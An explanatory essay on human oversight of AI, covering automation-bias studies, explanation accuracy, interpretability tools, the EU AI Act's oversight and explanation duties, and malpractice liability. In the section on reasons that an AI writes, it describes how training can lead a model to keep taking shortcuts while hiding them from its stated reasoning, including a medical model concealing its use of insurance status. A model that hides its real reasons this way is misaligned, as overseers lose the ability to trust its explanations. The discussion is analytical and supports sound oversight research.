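If staff accept explanations too readily, a hospital could change when staff see them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared several ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them suggestions with explanations and identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

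Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for it. The table combines the results for these last three designs.

| How people worked | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| Saw the suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Decided first, waited or asked | 27% | 57% |

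Making people think before seeing the AI's suggestion more than tripled their success rate when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people who never saw a suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. If so, thinking first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. This estimate is rough, and the combined results don't show whether deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than merely waiting for it.

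The apartment experiments give some further support for deciding first. In one version, people made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in earlier versions. Deciding first also keeps people in practice, which matters even if it helps them catch few extra errors.

In another approach, called *evaluative AI*, the AI gives evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one, and the person chooses. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. For each report, they had to choose the section of German law that the post broke. One group had no AI, another saw a single recommended section with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against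 several sections.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of the people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right section, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, 82.0% of those who saw the arguments chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the arguments also took longer. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those who saw a recommendation.

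Taken at face value, these figures favour showing a recommendation if the AI is wrong in less than about one case in seven. With a 5% error rate, people who saw a recommendation would be right in about 84.7% of cases, and people who saw arguments in about 81.6%. But if, when the AI was right, people who saw arguments did slightly worse only by chance, evaluative AI would do better at any error rate. So this method suits a mediocre AI, but the experiment was too small to show whether it suits a very good one.

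It is also unclear why the method worked. The people who saw arguments saw no recommendation, and removing the recommendation may have mattered more than adding the arguments. They also didn't write better reasons for their own reports. Among people who saw a recommendation, the most harmful AI errors were proposals of a section of the law closely related to the correct one. As AI improves, these errors are likely to make up a growing share of its remaining errors.

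### Inaccurate explanations and over-interpretation

Post hoc explanations only approximate the model they describe, which raises the practical question of how accurate they need to be. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 200 people to predict how an imaginary AI would classify irregular line graphs. The AI sorted the graphs into two classes according to whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip, and a heatmap showed people which stretch mattered.

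With fully correct heatmaps, people predicted the AI's choice 69.0% of the time. Their accuracy was 62.5% when only 85% of the highlighted stretch was in the right place, a drop that could be chance. With 70% in the right place, accuracy was 54.4%, and with 55% it was 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. A mostly correct heatmap may therefore be almost useless to someone with no other information. Doctors might lose less because they can also use their own knowledge.

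Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so user satisfaction isn't good evidence that an explanation works.

Incorrect explanations can also harm people's later performance. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with help from an AI. Those who read incorrect explanations did worse when they later did the task without the AI. This small example of mis-skilling suggests that trainees may learn an AI's faulty reasoning along with its wrong answers.

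People also infer more from accurate explanations than the explanations support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation didn't cover something the participants wanted to know, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. For example, someone may see that a factor counted against an applicant and wrongly infer that increasing it would help.

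Giving the participants more explanations didn't reliably correct such mistakes. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot did help by telling them what the explanation in front of them could not show, then offering one that answered their question. A hospital could similarly add a line under each heatmap saying that it shows which parts of the image influenced the model, not whether the finding is correct.

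### Reasons that an AI writes

Language models can give reasons with their answers, and many also write out their reasoning before answering. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. To test this, researchers need evidence of what the model did besides the explanation itself. For example, they can add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful.

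Training could accidentally make a model's reasoning less faithful. AI models sometimes find shortcuts in training, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them in its reasoning. If its developer penalises every mention, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and mention only 5. In the second case, anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by three-quarters, even though unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 10 to 25.

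Medical AI could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on doctors' ratings of its explanations, and doctors give low ratings to explanations that mention a patient's insurance. The model might stop using insurance status, or it might keep using it without mentioning it. The ratings would improve either way, so the company would have to test what affects the model's recommendations instead of relying on its explanations.

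Even unfaithful reasons can help with a single decision if the reader can verify them, as with the kidney test earlier. Four of Fok and Weld's five successful cases involved written rationales for answers to questions, which is encouraging for language models. But written rationales failed in other tests on their list, including one of answering questions about long documents. So an explanation's usefulness seems to depend on whether the reader can check the claim, not on whether it is in plain English.

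This suggests asking a medical language model for references instead of a long explanation. If it writes that a patient takes a blood thinner, it can link to the prescription, and the doctor can confirm the claim in seconds. But a link can't prove that the patient has no history of bleeding, so someone may need to ask the patient.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Some researchers try to find out what lies behind a model's written reasons by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Anthropic publishes such work in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which says of large language models in its introduction that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

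An October 2025 paper reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. If so, a model's account of its reasons may sometimes be accurate, but a doctor can't use this finding to decide which accounts to trust.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, describes how his team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks related to the safety of current models.

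None of this gives a doctor a dependable account of why an AI recommended a particular drug. Someone still has to trust an account of a model's internal activity, so Durán and Jongsma's objection to programs that explain other programs applies here too. But developers can test the tool that produces the account in a way that a doctor at the bedside can't. They could train a model to have a known hidden habit, such as favouring one manufacturer's drugs, and see whether the tool reveals it. Finding planted habits wouldn't guarantee that the tool could find unknown ones, but repeated failure would show that it wasn't ready.

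### Explanations for auditors and developers

Most of these experiments asked people to catch an error in a single case, often within minutes. Auditors and developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can look for the same fault across many cases and only need to recognise it once.

Suppose a model mistakes old age for pneumonia, and an inspector recognises the problem in only one of every 20 faulty heatmaps. The inspector would miss 95% of the faulty predictions when reviewing individual patients. But an audit of 100 faulty heatmaps would give the same inspector a better than 99% chance of noticing the fault at least once, if the chance of noticing it in each heatmap were independent. The hospital could then withdraw or retrain the model, which would protect every later patient. An auditor can also spend a day investigating a suspicion, for instance by comparing the model's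 predictions for patients just under and just over 80.

Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to debugging, audits and scientific discovery than to individual decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations of opaque models and instead have experts test and certify the models' performance. It still accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

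Performance tests alone would not be enough, because the original pneumonia models passed theirs while treating asthma as protective. Readable models and heatmaps collected over many patients are useful for finding such faults, but they have to be faithful, because an auditor wants to know what the model actually does.

The person deciding about one patient needs a quick way to check the model's answer, even if it doesn't show how the model works. This could be a mark at the site of a suspected bleed, a link to the relevant test result, a calculation that anyone can repeat, or a warning that the case is unusual. A hospital could give its radiologists these aids and send the heatmaps to its safety officer, who would review several hundred at a time.

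## What existing rules require of overseers

A radiologist with well-designed aids still needs the skill to use them, enough time, and the authority to disagree with the machine. Few laws guarantee all three. US regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to practise regularly. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to appoint competent overseers for some systems, but it doesn't specify how those overseers should stay competent. Other European rules let people affected by a decision ask for an explanation.

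### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

According to Gan and Gan, who cite the 2026 regulations, a reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That averages between four and five hours a week. Operators who fall short must do 40 hours of supervised shift work before they return. All operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

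An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots supports this emphasis on recent practice. Recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so it can't prove that practice made the difference, but it suggests that long experience doesn't replace recent practice.

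People can meet a required number of hours or landings without practising the skill that matters. A reactor operator could spend 56 hours watching a plant run itself, like the operators Bainbridge described, though the annual test could reveal a loss of skill. Takeoffs and landings mainly exercise a pilot's control of the aircraft, whereas the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis.

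In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, urged them to include manual flying in both training and ordinary service because it had seen an increase in handling errors. A working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But in 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying manually. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually.

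Hospitals could count practice more easily, because scan-reading software can record whether a radiologist gave an answer before seeing the AI's. But a radiologist could read the required number of scans and still get little practice at finding bleeds. If a rule required each radiologist to read 50 head scans a quarter without AI, and bleeds were as common as in Stockholm, the radiologist would see only about nine scans with bleeds a year. The rule would therefore also need to include a test on scans with known bleeds, much as reactor operators have to pass a test as well as work their shifts.

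### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its oversight rules to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as software that helps employers choose staff or helps judges research and interpret the law. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, which includes many medical devices. Keeping a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft European Commission guidelines.

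The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's part. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
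- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14's requirement on automation bias is weaker than it sounds. A provider might satisfy it with an on-screen warning, although Gan and Gan cite a review that found neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, even among experts. Measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch using the product would be more useful, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require providers to do this.

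Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 95% of true ones, and their errors are independent, 4% of false matches get through and the pair rejects nearly 10% of true ones. The second person adds much less protection if both tend to trust the machine in the same cases.

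Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as a hospital or court that uses one. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

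Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital could use these logs to look for repeated errors, but six months is a short time for finding rare ones. A hospital that does 4,000 head scans a year would have logs for about 2,000 scans, about 90 of them with bleeds. If the software missed nine of those bleeds, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The hospital would do better to keep its logs for several years, as far as data protection law allows.

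As Gan and Gan note, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. Article 26 requires deployers to use overseers who have the necessary competence, so a hospital whose radiologists had lost their skill would arguably be breaking the law. But without a compulsory test, the hospital and the regulator might not find out.

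A reactor licence covers a well-defined job. The AI Act is vaguer because it covers everything from recruitment to border control, and no single number of hours would suit all of these uses. The Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply both articles, and these could be more specific for particular professions. For radiologists, they could recommend regular tests with the software switched off.

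### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. In July 2026, EU lawmakers therefore adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

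| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies, but in a weaker form since July |
| Design systems for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including courts, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices |
| Appoint competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers | Starts on the same dates |
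| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but may have little effect yet |

Article 4 is the closest to a competence rule that clearly applies now. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a course, even if some of its radiologists learned little from it.

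Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates. If a company sells a product before the rules for it start, the product stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. A private clinic could still be using exempt software in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. If an update to the underlying model doesn't count as a significant change, a product could remain exempt while behaving quite differently from the version that was originally exempt.

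The rules for medical devices may also become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that providers needn't meet the same requirement twice. This could reduce the oversight features a manufacturer has to build under Article 14, but it would not change a hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent people to oversee the product.

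### Explanations for the people affected

Since 2018, Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice considered what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a ruling from February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and it argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be clear enough for an ordinary person to understand it and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the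 calculation is enough.

The court suggested that a firm could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a firm gives applicants two points for every month at their current address and requires 600 points. It could tell an applicant with 580 that another ten months would have been enough. If the firm had recorded the wrong moving date, the applicant would know what to correct. The explanation needn't reveal the whole formula. A model with many interacting factors would be harder to explain this way.

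Trade secrets may limit what the applicant sees, but the firm still has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the firm's interests against the applicant's.

This right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Signing whatever the computer proposes doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An organisation that adds a genuine reviewer may therefore no longer have to explain the system's logic, even though the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation.

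Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also applies when a person bases the decision on an AI's output. People can request an explanation if a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, an employer might say that software ranked an applicant 40th out of 200 for lacking a required qualification, and that a manager interviewed only the top 20.

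It is unclear how detailed these explanations must be. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer group, argues that they must let people challenge decisions effectively. The law firm Steptoe calls them a foundation for exercising one's rights. On that view, the employer couldn't just say that software had "assisted" the manager. But Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of how the model works, so the employer could perhaps explain what role the ranking played in the decision without being able to explain how the model produced it.

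The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the high-risk uses that the Act lists, except in critical infrastructure, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If a medical device misread a patient's scan, the patient would therefore usually have no such right. A patient whom software placed too low in an emergency queue might have it, because emergency triage is a listed use. Someone who loses in court could ask for an explanation of an AI's role in helping the judge interpret the law, in addition to the reasons judges already owe the parties. The right doesn't cover software that only removes names from rulings, and it is uncertain whether it covers some legal search tools.

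The timing is also confusing. *Article 86*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial guide to the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The July amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the article itself. The exemption for older systems refers to the Act as a whole, so Article 86 might not cover systems already in use. Until a court settles the matter, people would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

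### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on human judgement that people largely can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can point to the person overseeing a system instead of fixing it or asking whether to use it at all.

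Suppose a city wants to use a risk score that is wrong in 30% of cases. If a reviewer corrects one error in ten and never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, the final decisions will still be wrong in 27% of cases. Telling residents that a person makes the final decision could quiet their objections while leaving most of the errors in place.

The bail research supports part of Green's argument, since most judges who overrode the algorithm in one large city did worse than it did. Gaube and colleagues also accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and introduce new errors. But they think effective oversight is possible if organisations give people suitable roles, tools and working conditions. Green's evidence is strongest against relying on people to review individual decisions, so it doesn't rule out audits that cover many decisions.

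Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*. If regulators made providers prove this with experiments, a system whose reviewers couldn't catch its errors would fail. Green proposes something similar: an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would then review both. This argument is the best reply to Green, but it depends on enforcement. Article 14 doesn't prescribe such experiments, and providers will assess their own compliance for most listed uses.

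Under a strict interpretation of Article 14, effective oversight would mean catching errors one case at a time. Providers then couldn't sell an AI in the EU if it outperformed every available reviewer, even if it would help patients. But Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, independence and setting, so regular audits and the power to switch the system off might be enough, somewhat like the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilots. Green's concern would remain if the audits were too small to find serious faults.

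### Liability for following or overruling an AI

The risk of a lawsuit may matter more to a doctor than rules about oversight. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue that malpractice law could push doctors to follow AI. A doctor is generally negligent if their care falls below a standard based largely on what competent doctors do. Once an AI has a clearly better record than doctors, courts could decide that a competent doctor would use it. A doctor who overruled the AI and was wrong would then find it hard to defend against a lawsuit.

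This could discourage even good overrides. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that the AI is wrong and that their own diagnosis is right. Suppose also that patients successfully sue in 5% of cases where a doctor follows a wrong AI, because the doctor can point to the AI's record, and in 25% of cases where a doctor wrongly overrules it. The doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit is then 3% if they follow the AI (60% of 5%) and 10% if they overrule it (40% of 25%). Overruling it gives the patient a better chance of a correct diagnosis, but following it is safer for the doctor. With these invented figures, overruling the AI is safer for the doctor only if they are more than 83% sure it is wrong.

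Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau fear that such pressure would eventually leave diagnosis to machines alone. Fewer doctors could then check the systems or supply new diagnoses to train them. They suggest changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful role in diagnosis. This would protect expertise, but it would harm today's patients if doctors made the AI's results worse. A practice rule like the one for reactor operators could preserve some of this expertise without giving doctors the final say in every case.

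Malpractice law could at first make doctors too reluctant to follow a good AI system. While most doctors still work without one, a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation is departing from normal practice and could be blamed if it turns out badly. Once using the system is standard, the law could instead make doctors too reluctant to overrule it.

Overseers can also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the valve had received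 the command to close, not whether it had closed. Many accounts still blamed the accident mainly on operator error.

If a hospital expects a radiologist to read 200 scans an hour, the radiologist has 18 seconds for each, too little time to look for a bleed that the software missed. The radiologist would still sign the report. Gaube and colleagues describe this as giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

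If liability followed control, the hospital would be liable for the workload, the manufacturer for defects in the software, and the radiologist only for careless work under reasonable conditions. Article 26 is a step in this direction because it makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support, but it doesn't settle who must compensate an injured patient. The logs that deployers must keep could help a court decide, if they show what the software displayed and how much time the radiologist had to review it.
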